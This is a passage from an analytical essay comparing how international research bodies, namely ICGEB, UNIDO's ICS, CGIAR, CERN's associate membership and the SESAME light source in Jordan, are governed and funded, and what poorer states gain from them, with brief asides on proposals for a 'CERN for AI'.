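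McConnell defended the split as realistic. It put one laboratory where he thought it would be easier to attract established scientists and the other among the problems they would work on. The objectors had a good point about procedure, since no published comparison of the bids led to this pair. But Italy had made the largest offer, his committee had highly recommended Trieste, and India had support from Cuba and others, so a careful comparison might well have chosen the same two sites.

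The quarrel also showed that little of the money on offer was meant to support an international centre wherever it was built. Most of it would have paid for buildings, equipment and staff in the bidder's own country, and bidders that lost generally withdrew their money.

### Six years to a laboratory

The Trieste laboratory was ready around 1987, six years after the first proposal. It began with 900 square metres of laboratory and office space, according to Bono's news story in *The Scientist*, *UN Opens Trieste Biotech Lab*. Each of the two laboratories was due to have 30 scientists, 20 postdoctoral researchers and 40 technicians, which would make the whole centre about three times the size planned in 1981. The New Delhi laboratory had only just got a director. The original project leader, Burke Zimmerman, had left abruptly two years before.

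| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1981 | Scientists propose the centre |
| December 1982 | Governments agree to set it up |
| September 1983 | 25 states sign the statutes |
| April 1984 | Delegates choose Trieste and New Delhi |
| About 1987 | Trieste laboratory opens |
| 1994 | Statutes come into force and ICGEB becomes independent |

ICGEB took nearly as long to get from an idea to a building as the gene technology industry had taken to get from its first company to insulin on the market, which was about seven years. By May 1983, McConnell's committee was already warning that the gap between advanced and poorer countries had grown since 1981 because research in the advanced countries was speeding up.

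Much of the delay was avoidable. UNIDO recorded that, in Belgrade, Belgium offered 2,700 square metres of finished space at the University of Louvain and said work could start in a month or two. India also offered temporary laboratories. Some delegates suggested beginning with training, since the centre would take time. Accepting Belgium's offer would have meant a European site, and Belgium made clear that others would have to guarantee $7–8 million a year for running costs. But the governments could have started courses in borrowed rooms before deciding where to put the permanent laboratory.

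How much the delay mattered depends on what the centre was for. McConnell argued that developing countries mainly lacked basic molecular biology, which was still worth teaching six years later. The same delay would do far more harm to a body meant to keep up with commercial products, and AI products change faster than drugs did in the 1980s.

### Every member has a seat, but the hosts pay

UNIDO reported that the statutes made contributions voluntary for the first five years, after which the board could consider charging each member an annual fee. Brazil, Chile, Congo and Guatemala still had reservations about the financial articles. UNIDO's executive director, Abd-El Rahman Khane, warned at Madrid that the centre's scientists would eventually need fixed contributions to work without worrying about the future. When the Trieste laboratory opened, Bono found the directors uncertain about funding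 and worried about attracting good senior staff, many of whom would be appointed for only two or three years.

ICGEB's membership has since more than doubled, and its board gives developing countries a formal share in control, which they lack at ICTP. ICGEB offers fellowships and research grants to scientists from its member states. The Vienna decision let the board consider turning affiliated centres into full components after three years, which left room for more laboratories, such as the later one in Cape Town.

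But the hosts still provide most of the money, and a seat on the board does not cancel out the influence this gives them. Italy could block a compromise in 1984 because no plan for Trieste could work without it. A host that pays can keep its own laboratory open, as India did when the Italian money for New Delhi stopped, so it makes sense to choose hosts that badly want one. This is less helpful to members without a laboratory, who depend on the hosts continuing to welcome foreigners.

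The growth in membership suggests that governments find ICGEB worth joining. It is much weaker evidence that the science is good, since governments may join for diplomatic reasons or because membership costs little.

McConnell proposed judging ICGEB by a stricter test, whether it did better than rich countries' aid programmes. He wrote that those programmes had failed to establish molecular biology in developing countries, partly because students did not return and partly because those who did had poor laboratories. Developing countries believed that an international programme under their own supervision would do better.

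He therefore advised against reserving fellowships for particular countries. If ICGEB had to reserve them, he wanted the scientist to meet an objective standard of ability and the home country to show that the scientist could continue their research there under reasonable conditions. The second condition addresses a weakness in most training schemes, which choose the person carefully and ignore the laboratory they will return to. But it would exclude scientists from the countries with the worst laboratories, much as ICTP's associateships exclude physicists with no university post.

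### The other centre in Trieste

Trieste also had a centre that UNIDO kept under its own control, the International Centre for Science and High Technology (ICS). It was meant to help developing countries, and countries moving away from central planning, choose, acquire and use technology. Its fields were chemistry, the environment, new materials and technology management.

According to *International Centre for Science and High Technology* (2003), a report by UNIDO's director-general, ICS held more than 90 events in 2001 and 2002 for over 4,000 people from more than 90 countries, or about 45 people per event. It also surveyed technologies, such as those for destroying toxic chemicals, and UNIDO used the surveys to promote its own projects. For other UNIDO projects, ICS trained Algerian managers and Sudanese engineers on environmental issues.

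These figures count the people ICS reached but don't cover what they did afterwards. Several of the activities may well have been useful, but most were training, surveys and project promotion, which a UNIDO department or a consulting firm could also have done.

ICS had little independence. UNIDO's branches jointly planned its programmes, and the director-general's report counted this as an achievement. When ICS changed its strategy in 2002, the Italian foreign minister and the head of UNIDO confirmed the change at a bilateral meeting. Italy wanted ICS to have a formal agreement with its host and a new statute like those of other UN centres, but the statute was still a draft in 2003. UNIDO's member states had asked the director-general to show how ICS's work was relevant to UNIDO's. A centre with its own members would not have had to justify itself to another organisation.

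ICGEB's statutes took three years of argument and another decade of waiting, but they gave it members, a board and a legal existence separate from UNIDO. McConnell also expected the research done in ICGEB's laboratories to give it authority with governments. ICS had to give advice without the authority of either its own statutes or laboratory research.

Both centres were in the same city and began under the same UN organisation, so neither the city nor the organisation can explain the difference. However, the centres worked on different subjects, and ICGEB had a second host, India, with a strong interest in keeping it going. These effects are hard to separate with only two cases. The safest conclusion is that ICS was easier to close or reshape because fewer governments had a stake in it.

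## Who decides when donors pay for research in poorer countries?

The host state paid most of the costs of both Trieste centres. In crop research, dozens of governments, development banks and foundations have shared the cost of the CGIAR network (originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research) since 1971, and most of its laboratories are in developing countries. Since no single state can close CGIAR by cutting its funding, we might expect poorer countries to have more say there than at the Trieste centres.

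### Independent centres with other people's money

In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying for crop breeding in Mexico, and in 1960 it and the Ford Foundation set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT). Breeders at the two centres produced short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted these varieties so quickly that people called the change the Green Revolution. Two more centres followed in Colombia and Nigeria.

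The foundations wanted others to share the cost. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) puts the first commitment, in 1971, at $20.2 million a year from 16 donors. In 2017 CGIAR had 81 members and 16 centres, and spent about $866 million.

Each centre kept its own board, rules and agreement with its host country rather than becoming a branch of a parent organisation, and CGIAR (2026) still defines the centres as independent legal entities. But they had little income apart from what donors chose to give, so a director who wanted to ignore one donor safely had to find another.

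### What a seat costs

Donors and developing countries now sit together on the CGIAR Council, which approves research programmes and divides up the unrestricted money. The council has up to 15 seats for funders and five for developing countries. Funders can also gain up to five temporary seats by pledging money for at least three years. These extra seats had brought the council to 24 voting members by June 2026, reducing the developing countries' share from 25% to 21%. India and the African Development Bank also have their own seats.

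Each of the five seats covers a whole region. CGIAR's list of members shows Nigeria representing sub-Saharan Africa, with Kenya as its alternate, although about half of CGIAR's research focuses on that region.

The council tries to decide by consensus, which allows any voting member to block a proposal. If consensus fails, two members can force a vote. To pass, the proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, and its supporters must represent funders that supply two-thirds of contributions. In a full council of 24, nine members can defeat a proposal, but the five developing-country seats, India and the African Development Bank add up to only seven. They could not block it through the contributions requirement either, because low- and middle-income countries provided 8.5% of CGIAR's funding in 2017. The five largest funders provided 45% that year, enough to block any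 proposal if they acted together.

The rules also favour unrestricted money. To qualify for an ordinary seat, a funder must give at least $10 million over three years, but unrestricted money counts triple. A government that attached no conditions could therefore qualify with about $3.4 million. The same weights apply when the council votes. The World Bank has the most roles, since it may nominate the chair, votes as a member and holds the pooled funds as trustee.

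Developing countries hold 21% of the seats and contribute less than 10% of the money, but they can't stop the donors in a contested vote. In November 2025, a working group on attracting more pooled funding made proposals that would have weakened their influence further. According to Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, the group wanted to remove the limit on funders' seats and admit every funder that met a rising threshold. The rules the council adopted in June 2026 kept the limit.

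### The merger that came undone

CGIAR has reorganised itself repeatedly. In 2010 the centres formed a consortium, with a separate council for the donors. In 2016 a single System Council replaced the donors' council and the consortium's board (IISD, 2016). In late 2019 the System Council backed a bigger change, known as One CGIAR. The centres would stay legally separate but share one management team and one board, whose members would hold a majority of the votes on the centres' own boards.

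There was a reasonable case for the merger, since centres competed for the same grants and sometimes duplicated each other's work. But in July 2020 the forestry centre in Indonesia and the agroforestry centre in Kenya voted against it. *'One CGIAR' with Two Tiers of Influence* (2020), a critical article in Global Issues, quoted insiders as saying that governments and research institutes in the global South were generally opposed as well, while the big funders were in favour. It also reported that CGIAR had been offered a larger budget if the merger went through, and that centres resisting it had allegedly been threatened with cuts. These claims come from unnamed people in an opinion piece, so they show at most that the opponents felt under pressure.

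The shared board lasted only a few years. In CGIAR's *Unified Governance Review Update* (2023), officials told the council that the arrangement had "fatal flaws" and proposed a looser partnership. The centres later asked that their own board chairs hold a majority on the common board. Since 15 June 2026, according to CGIAR, that board has had 12 centre chairs and six independent members. Its chair is Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia.

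The donors gave up some power in this last reform, because the council can no longer appoint or dismiss board members. That power went to the centres, not to developing-country governments. The reform also abolished a nominations committee on which host countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas had three places. The two centres that voted no, now merged as the Landscape Alliance, have still not fully rejoined. In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026), Renaud Seligmann, the council's chair, recorded that members wanted the alliance to take up its seat on the board.

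Even CGIAR's supporters doubt that reorganising it was worth the effort. Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey lead an American and an Australian organisation that campaign for this research. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026), they complain that "countless millions of dollars" were spent on reorganisation with little result. They blame the centres' culture more than their structure, and argue that reorganising will not get centres to work together while the incentives still favour competition. They want the centres' leaders to set an example, and say more flexible funding is one of several measures that would help.

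### When core funding becomes project funding

Until the early 1980s, about three-quarters of CGIAR's money was core funding. Alston and colleagues found that the share had fallen to about half by 2000 and a third by 2010, and fell faster after 2014.

Money now reaches the centres through channels that CGIAR calls windows, or through direct grants. The table combines the council's rules with the budget that CGIAR (2025) approved for 2026.

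| Channel | Who chooses the purpose | Weight towards a council seat | New money expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | The council, across the whole network | 3 | $104.1m |
| Window 2 | The donor picks a research programme | 2 | $92.5m |
| Window 3 and direct grants | The donor picks a centre or project | 1 | about $485m |

The last figure is an estimate based on CGIAR's 2% levy on such grants. CGIAR expected the levy to raise $9.7 million, which implies about $485 million in grants. If that is right, only about 15% of the new money for 2026 was free of conditions. The true share is lower if the levy isn't collected on some grants.

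Donors have understandable reasons for earmarking. A minister can tell taxpayers that their money paid for drought-tolerant maize in Kenya, but a contribution to a general fund is harder to explain. The working group's terms of reference acknowledged that pooled funding can limit donors' ability to focus on what interests them.

One problem for the centres is uncertainty about funding. When CGIAR drew up its 2026 budget in November 2025, about 60% of the pooled money it hoped to receive had been pledged but not committed in writing. It told the centres how much pooled money they could expect on 18 December, two weeks before the year began (CGIAR, 2026). In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the chair thanked Switzerland for committing $15.5 million for 2025 at a meeting held that December. Breeding a new crop variety takes many years, so it is hard to do well when funding is confirmed this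 late.

Work that everyone needs but few donors want to fund as a project also suffers. The centres' genebanks hold about 700,000 samples of crops and their relatives, which breeders search for useful traits such as resistance to a new disease. CGIAR protects the genebanks' share of the pooled money, but that money is shrinking.

It is less clear that earmarking has harmed the research itself. Alston and colleagues say that CGIAR scaled back crop breeding because it took on forestry, fish and the environment without enough extra money. Donors' preferences probably contributed, but a network with plenty of core funding could also have taken on too much. Fowler and Coffey blame short-term project funding more directly and want each donor to give at least 75% of its regular contribution as general support. Their definition includes general support for a single centre, so donors could still choose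 which centres to fund.

### The cuts of 2025

The United States helped found CGIAR and was still one of its main funders in 2025, when the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID. An official told Agri-Pulse that the agency had shut down all but one of its agricultural innovation programmes within a few months (*Inside the Hail Mary to save USAID's ag innovation work*).

Alcorn's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* reports that CIMMYT lost about 40% of its budget, or roughly $80 million, as other donors also pulled back, and that its leaders warned it might not survive another year without new money. Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT, formed by merging the Colombian institute with a plant-diversity institute in Rome, took in $177 million in 2025 and carried out $188 million of work. Its *Finances* puts its reserves at 86 days of spending.

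CGIAR had planned to spend $344 million of pooled money in 2025 but expected to spend about $264 million. Its 2026 budget was $221 million, 36% below its 2025 plan. A fifth of this, $44 million, went to the central office, including money for independent evaluation and some research projects. The office's share was this large even though it had cut its budget by 26% for 2025 and by another 15% that April.

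Several donors cut back at once, so having many of them did not protect the individual centres. It still protected the network as a whole better than one host could have, because the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and European governments kept paying. The damage varied between centres because they had different mixes of donors.

The United States also kept its place in the council. CGIAR's *System Council Funder / Temporary Voting Seat Reconciliation* (2025) lists it first among the funders eligible for a seat and notes that its participation was awaiting a decision in Washington. American delegates sat as voting members in June 2026. Eligibility was based on contributions from 2022 to 2024, so a donor can cut its funding and keep its vote for some time.

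These cuts also went against the donor's own interests. Alcorn reports that about 60% of American wheat varieties trace back to CIMMYT's work. Alston and colleagues cite an earlier study estimating that the United States alone gained more from CGIAR wheat and rice than the entire network cost.

### What the research returned

Alston and colleagues estimated CGIAR's benefit-cost ratio, the value of its benefits divided by its costs, with both adjusted for when they occurred. They used three methods:

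1. They collected published estimates of the returns to agricultural research and converted them to a common measure. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D*, they give the total as 722 estimates, 170 of them for CGIAR. The median ratio was about 10 to 1.
2. They added up the benefits of nine large crop-breeding projects, which came to $1,783 billion, and credited CGIAR with a quarter. Set against the $59.7 billion cost of the whole network, including all its other research, this gives 7.5 to 1.
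3. They assumed that public research caused half the growth in agricultural productivity in developing countries since 1960. This gives about 10 to 1 for CGIAR and national institutes combined.

The second method is the most convincing because it counts CGIAR's failures as costs with no benefits. The quarter share of benefits credited to CGIAR is a guess, but CGIAR would break even with credit for only about 3%. The third method depends almost entirely on the assumption that research caused half the growth, though roads, schooling and irrigation also raised yields. The first may give too high an estimate because evaluators tend to study projects that worked.

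The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, an advocacy group, commissioned the study, according to the foreword of the study's short version, *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020). The study later appeared in an academic journal as *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022). More seriously, Alston, Pardey and Rao did not measure effects on poverty, although they argue that most of the gains went to poor people because poor people grow and eat staple crops. The ratios also don't show how much to subtract for environmental damage. Seligmann himself wrote that the Green Revolution came "at a high cost to planetary and human health".

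In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), the economists Gollin, Hansen and Wingender estimated that improved crop varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They compared countries that benefited at different times. Breeders released improved varieties of some crops earlier than others, and countries grow different crops because of their soil and climate, so a country suited to wheat or rice benefited early, whatever its government did. The economists also calculated that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010.

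This design deals better with the problem of evaluators selecting successful cases. It still assumes that early and late beneficiaries would otherwise have grown at similar rates, which is debatable because many rice- and wheat-growing countries in Asia were also industrialising. It also measures the effect of the crop varieties rather than the effect of CGIAR, and national breeders developed or adapted many of those varieties. The two studies are not fully independent, because Gollin was on the review team for the first.

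The international institutes' research was very likely worth far more than it cost. But Alston and colleagues found the same median ratio of benefits to costs, 10 to 1, for research by national institutes in developing countries. National and international institutes worked together on many of the same crops, so a donor can't use these ratios to decide which to fund.

### Did national research systems grow?

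Some countries greatly increased their public spending on agricultural research. Alston and colleagues estimate that middle-income countries accounted for 52% of the world total by 2015. China overtook the United States in 2010, and China, India and Brazil together made up 30% of the total.

Many poorer countries fell behind. The 100 countries that spent the least are home to 13% of the world's people. Their share of public spending fell from 12% in 1971 to 4.3% in 2015. Nearly a third of the 44 sub-Saharan countries with data spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

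The centres can't take much credit for the increase in spending. Their budgets equalled 1.2% of public spending on agricultural research in developing countries in 1971 and 4.2% in 2015. Research spending in China, India and Brazil grew because their governments paid for it, much as local money helped ICTP's partner institute in Brazil succeed.

The centres gave national scientists better material, including breeding lines to cross with local varieties, and most of the centres' measured successes were joint work. A national institute with enough staff can benefit greatly from such a partnership. Seligmann praised Türkiye's agricultural research directorate for spreading improved wheat across Central Asia. Countries whose institutes have nobody to test the seed benefit less.

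CGIAR once had a centre that advised governments on running their own research institutes, the International Service for National Agricultural Research (ISNAR), but it closed in 2004. The International Food Policy Research Institute, itself a CGIAR centre, called for a new body like ISNAR, or at least a return to its agenda, in *Agrifood science in transition* (2025). National institutes are also organising themselves. In 2025 the steering committee of the Global Forum on Agricultural Research and Innovation approved a governance model and budget for a worldwide consortium of national systems (GFAiR, 2025).

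The centres may also have weakened some national institutes. A centre that pays international salaries can outbid a government institute for a plant breeder, and a donor with a fixed budget may prefer a well-run centre to a struggling ministry. In Africa the centres are big enough for this to matter, since half of CGIAR's spending in 2015 would have equalled about a sixth of what all the region's public institutes spent.

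CGIAR's share of spending rose while the poorest countries' share fell, which is consistent with that worry. But the figures fit equally well if governments cut research for their own reasons while the centres kept some of it going. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know where the centres' local scientists had worked before, and whether donors cut their grants to national institutes when they gave more to the centres.

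### Did priorities follow the donors?

Critics from opposite camps say that donors decide. The article against One CGIAR, which Inter Press Service first published, argues that a few donors control the money and the agenda, and that many of them are reluctant to move away from Green Revolution methods. It adds that in the mid-1990s, men from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia made up 85% of board chairs and directors. Fowler and Coffey, by contrast, think donors' passing fashions have pulled the centres away from raising yields. They count eight science programmes, three "accelerators" and five impact areas covering 13 concepts, and say that this gives no basis for setting priorities.

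Both complaints can be true if different donors want different things. A network that depends on all of them could keep its old breeding programmes and add something new for each funder, without choosing between them.

Supporters can reply that farmers had the final say, since nobody could make millions of smallholders plant a new variety every season. Fowler and Coffey report that crops developed with CGIAR's help now cover 221 million hectares, which is good evidence that the seed was useful. But farmers and their governments could only accept or refuse what the centres offered, so this does not show that they would have chosen the same research.

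A second reply is that developing countries could buy more influence if they wanted it. Middle-income countries together now spend more on public agricultural research than rich ones, but they contribute little to CGIAR. India has a funder's seat, and the United Arab Emirates, a rich state but a new donor, got one by pledging money. The reply is fair for Brazil or China, which could easily afford the $3.4 million, but much less fair for the poorest countries, which rely most on the centres because their own institutes are weak. In June 2026 the council promised to involve regional groups of national research organisations in its discussions, but without giving them a vote.

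## What do poorer states gain by joining a shared laboratory?

CGIAR's centres could send seed to the countries they served, but a particle accelerator stays in one place, costs more than most governments can pay alone, and is useful only to scientists who can travel to it or analyse its data. Two laboratories built around such machines have let poorer states in on very different terms. CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide. States outside its full membership can pay for partial rights. SESAME, a smaller laboratory in Jordan, belongs to its members, most of which are developing countries.

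### One vote for each member

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) gives each member state one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Members contribute in proportion to their net national income, averaged over three years. The Council, where their governments meet, can reduce the contribution of a member with a low income per person. For 2026, CERN is charging Germany 251.9 million Swiss francs (CHF), a fifth of the members' total, and Estonia CHF 2.1 million.

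Adopting a budget requires two-thirds of the members voting, or 17 if all 25 vote. The 17 smallest contributors together pay only 23% of the total, so in principle they could outvote the eight largest, including Germany, Britain, France and Italy. CGIAR's rules would prevent this because they require the winning side to represent two-thirds of the money as well.

Small members are unlikely to keep outvoting large contributors. The Council makes most decisions by consensus, according to The Hindu, and a large contributor that kept losing could leave at the end of the following financial year. Still, an equal vote protects a small state. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, for example, so Estonia alone could block one.

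Few poorer states have been able to use these rights. Until 2010 only European countries could join, and Israel is still the only full member from outside Europe.

### What an associate pays for

In June 2010 the Council created a cheaper status, associate member state. Cyprus signed one of the most recent agreements in August 2025, and its text in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus (2026) sets out the standard terms in detail.

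| | Full member | Associate member |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | Share based on national income | At least 10% of that share, and never less than a fixed minimum |
| Council | One vote | May attend and speak except at closed meetings; no vote |
| Jobs at CERN | All posts | Limited-duration staff contracts, graduate and student places |
| Contracts for firms | May bid | May bid |
| Ceiling on jobs and contracts | None | In principle, the state's yearly payment |

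The ceiling matters most for a poorer state. Each year CERN compares what it spends on an associate's nationals and firms with what the state pays. If that spending gets close to the payment, CERN can stop considering the country's firms for new contracts and its people for new posts until the spending falls. In principle, an associate cannot get back more in wages and orders than it puts in. If a country produces more good engineers than its payment covers, CERN does not have to hire them.

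The minimum payment is hard on small scientific communities. The Council set it at CHF 1 million in 2019 and has since raised it with CERN's costs. Cyprus, which had 12 scientists working on CERN's experiments at the end of 2024, is due to pay CHF 1.15 million for 2026. The same minimum would make little sense for Nigeria or Madagascar, which had one such scientist each. CERN's *Member States* lists 11 associates, of which six are European and none is African.

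European states, and others that qualify, can also join as associates on the way to full membership. According to slides by Emmanuel Tsesmelis, a CERN official, they first pay at least 25% of the full contribution, then more each year. Slovenia completed this route in June 2025, and CERN charged it a one-off entry payment of CHF 4.1 million, a little more than a full year's contribution. Cyprus started the same route but turned back. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025) records that inspectors found its research community too small and in need of more funding. CERN expects a country to have built up its own physics before it gets a vote, nearly the reverse of Salam's plan for ICTP.

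### Pakistan, India and Brazil

Pakistan became an associate member of CERN in 2015, India in January 2017 and Brazil in March 2024. CERN's "users" are scientists who work on its experiments but are employed elsewhere, and CERN counts them by the country of their home institute. The table combines CERN's *Users Statistics 2016* (2018) with later counts by Tsesmelis (2024) and CERN (2025). The payment per user is the 2026 contribution divided by the number of users at the end of 2024.

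| | Pakistan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution for 2026 | CHF 2.0m | CHF 18.9m | CHF 11.0m |
| Users, 2016 | 33 | 194 | 131 |
| Users, end of 2023 | 30 | 145 | 135 |
| Users, end of 2024 | 35 | 158 | 141 |
| Payment per user | CHF 57,000 | CHF 120,000 | CHF 78,000 |

By this measure the associates get a fairly good price, since full members pay about CHF 160,000 per user. But joining did not bring more scientists to CERN. India had 207 users in 2018, its second year as an associate, according to CERN's *Users Statistics 2018* (2019). By 2024 it had about a quarter fewer, although CERN's total hardly changed between 2019 and 2024. Pakistan's numbers have stayed flat for eight years. It is too early to judge Brazil.

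These counts go by the country of a user's institute, so an Indian physicist at a university in Texas would count towards the United States. In 2016 only 54% of the users from American institutes were American citizens. India may have more citizens at CERN than the table suggests, but its own laboratories do not employ the additional ones.

Contracts were supposed to be one of the main gains. An Indian quoted by The Hindu thought the most significant result of joining CERN was that Indian industry could bid to build sophisticated equipment. CERN measures each country's gain from contracts with a "return coefficient", the country's share of the value of CERN's supply contracts divided by its share of the contributions. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists India as "poorly balanced" for 2026, meaning its coefficient is below 1. In all, 24 of the 36 countries on the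 list are in this group, including Germany and Britain. Brazil is too, but it joined too recently for a four-year average, according to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*.

Pakistan has done better. It has already reached its ceiling for 2026, so CERN is spending about as much on Pakistani firms and staff as Pakistan pays in. This is a good result for a small contributor, although the ceiling also stops CERN from spending more there.

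Brazil's clearest gain so far is in training. CNPEM, the centre that runs Brazil's light source, reports that 30 Brazilians joined CERN's programmes in 2025, three times as many as the year before. There were about 1,780 applications. The places are paid and open to mechanical and electrical engineers as well as physicists. A university could not have offered its engineers these places by joining an experiment.

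### The universities were there first

Physicists from all three countries worked at CERN through their universities long before their governments joined. A university or national laboratory can join an experiment even if its government is not a member of CERN. It builds or pays for part of the detector and contributes to the running costs, and in return gets access to the data and a place on the list of authors.

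According to CERN (2022), India's Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1996 to help build the Large Hadron Collider and two of its detectors, more than twenty years before India became an associate member. India also runs two computing centres in the network that processes the collider's data. Brazilian physicists first took part in CERN's work in the 1980s, according to *Brazilian input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025). At the end of 2024, China had 472 CERN users under a cooperation agreement, more than Pakistan, India and Brazil combined, and the United States, an observer, had 2,101.

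This route is also much cheaper than associate membership. According to Carla Göbel, a physicist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, the four large collider experiments charged Brazilian groups between CHF 5,500 and CHF 12,000 per author each year for maintenance and operation. For 80 Brazilian authors this came to about CHF 710,000, roughly a fifteenth of Brazil's contribution as an associate member. Brazil also has to pay for upgrades, data processing and travel. CNPq, the national research council, covers researchers' travel and living costs, according to its president, Galvao (2024).

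The contribution does not cover any of these costs. A government that joins CERN but cuts the grants that send physicists there would have paid for access that few people could use, and India's falling numbers are at least a warning. The case for joining therefore rests mostly on jobs, student places, contracts and a seat at the laboratory's meetings, which universities could not get by themselves. A government that only wants its physicists to have data can fund their groups without joining.

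Universities can use the cheaper route because CERN's experiments need many people and its convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A company that owns an AI model has no such duty to publish.

### Late payments

Brazil took 15 years to become an associate member of CERN, according to *Kicking-off Brazil's status as a CERN Associate Member State* (Mele, 2024). Talks began in 2009 and Brazil applied in 2012, but the process stopped in 2013 and didn't restart until 2019. The agreement was signed in 2022, and Congress and the presidency took two more years to approve it.

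Paying the contributions has also been difficult. The table, based on CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* (2026), shows the percentage of each year's contributions still unpaid.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Associates | 0% | 22% | 45% | 77% | 50% |

CERN does not name the late payers there, but the associates other than India account for only 56% of the associates' bill for 2026. If the shares were similar in 2024, India must have been one of the late payers. The money may have arrived later, but the figures do not show whether old debts were settled.

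In March 2025 CERN's Finance Committee held a closed session on what to do about associate members that are behind on their contributions, according to CERN's *Report of Contributions* (2025). The membership agreements already allow penalties. Brazil's agreement, as published by its Senado Federal, suspends the country's rights if it has not paid the previous year's contribution in full by the time CERN issues its annual report. Cyprus's newer agreement lets the Council decide the penalty.

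CERN can be patient with its associate members because it depends little on their money. It reports that they contributed CHF 40.9 million of its CHF 1,438 million in revenue in 2025, or less than 3%. If they all stopped paying, CERN would have to delay some projects, but the collider would keep running.

### A second-hand machine in Jordan

SESAME is a synchrotron light source, a ring in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light. The electrons give off very bright X-rays and infrared light when magnets bend their path. Beamlines carry this light to stations where scientists use it to examine samples such as proteins, battery materials or ancient bones. A light source suits poorer countries better than a collider does, because almost all of them have chemists, biologists and archaeologists, while few have many particle physicists.

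Salam had wanted an international light source in the Middle East years before anyone found a way to pay for one. The opportunity came in 1997, when Berlin was about to replace its synchrotron, BESSY I. The American physicist Herman Winick and the German physicist Gustav-Adolf Voss proposed giving the old machine to the region. Germany agreed, UNESCO sponsored the project, and Jordan won the contest to host it by offering land and a building at Allan, north-west of Amman. The parts went to Jordan in 2002, and the laboratory was legally established in 2004.

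The old ring's energy was too low to produce the hard X-rays that many users wanted, so the founders built a new main ring with about three times the energy and kept the German equipment to give the electrons their first acceleration. The new ring made SESAME a much better laboratory, but it also made the project slower and more expensive. In December 2013 the roof of its building collapsed under snow. King Abdullah II of Jordan opened the laboratory in May 2017, 20 years after the original proposal, and the first users arrived in 2018.

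SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Türkiye. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Türkiye does not recognise Cyprus. In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME's meetings, and Iran blamed Israel. Iranian and Israeli delegates continued to sit on the same council.

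### Who paid for SESAME?

Members pay yearly dues to run the laboratory, and several have paid late or not at all. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each promised an extra $5 million for construction. International sanctions on Iran's banks then blocked its payments. CERN's rules on arrears would not solve the problem of a member that wants to pay but cannot.

Outsiders paid for much of the equipment. The European Union gave €5 million for the new ring's magnets through a project that CERN managed. CERN's engineers designed the magnets, and workshops in Cyprus, Pakistan and Türkiye made some of the magnets and coils, so industry in the member states gained experience. Italy paid for the cavities that keep the electrons at full energy. A German group donated the first X-ray beamline, which it had used at the European synchrotron in Grenoble.

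SESAME's synchrotron uses a great deal of electricity, and the cost nearly made the finished machine unaffordable. Attacks on the pipeline that brought Egyptian gas to Jordan had driven up Jordan's electricity prices after 2011. A solar plant of about 6.5 megawatts, built with about €7 million of European money, opened in 2019. It feeds the national grid and offsets what SESAME uses. Donors usually prefer to pay for equipment rather than running costs, so funding equipment that cuts running costs was a clever solution.

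SESAME had five beamlines by 2023. The Helmholtz Association, a German research organisation, paid €3.5 million for one, and the EU paid €6 million for another, which makes three-dimensional X-ray images. The European synchrotron in Grenoble has more than 40 beamlines, so SESAME can host only a small fraction as much research, and we should expect it to publish few papers. Its value to the region depends more on who gets to use it than on the number of papers.

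Some of SESAME's leaders also came from outside the region. Its first three council presidents, Herwig Schopper, Chris Llewellyn Smith and Rolf Heuer, had all been directors-general of CERN. Two successive scientific directors, Giorgio Paolucci and Andrea Lausi, came from the light source in Trieste. The region had never had such a ring, so it would have been hard to find anyone there with experience of building one. But Khaled Toukan, the director for many years, was Jordanian, and Gihan Kamel, an Egyptian, has run the infrared beamline.

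### Buying entry or owning the machine

Pakistan, India and Brazil pay for limited access to CERN, the best laboratory in the field. CERN would exist without them, and they carry almost none of the risk, but they have no vote on what it builds. SESAME's members decide what their laboratory does, but nobody else has to keep it open if they stop paying. Pakistan, Cyprus and Türkiye are associate members of CERN and members of SESAME, and Israel is a full member of CERN and also belongs to SESAME, so these states evidently don't think one replaces the other.

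Ownership gives SESAME's members less control than the statutes suggest, because outsiders choose which beamlines to pay for. Earmarked grants cause the same problem at CGIAR. But donors paid because the laboratory belonged to the region and brought enemies together. An ordinary Jordanian national laboratory would probably have attracted much less money.

The better arrangement depends on what a country lacks. India has strong physics groups, large engineering firms and its own light source, so it can use what CERN offers, and its fee is small next to its budget. A country with a handful of physicists gains little from associate status at CERN, and more from a nearby machine that its chemists and archaeologists can also use. People who call for a "CERN for AI" seldom say which of these arrangements they have in mind for poorer states.

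### Neutrality

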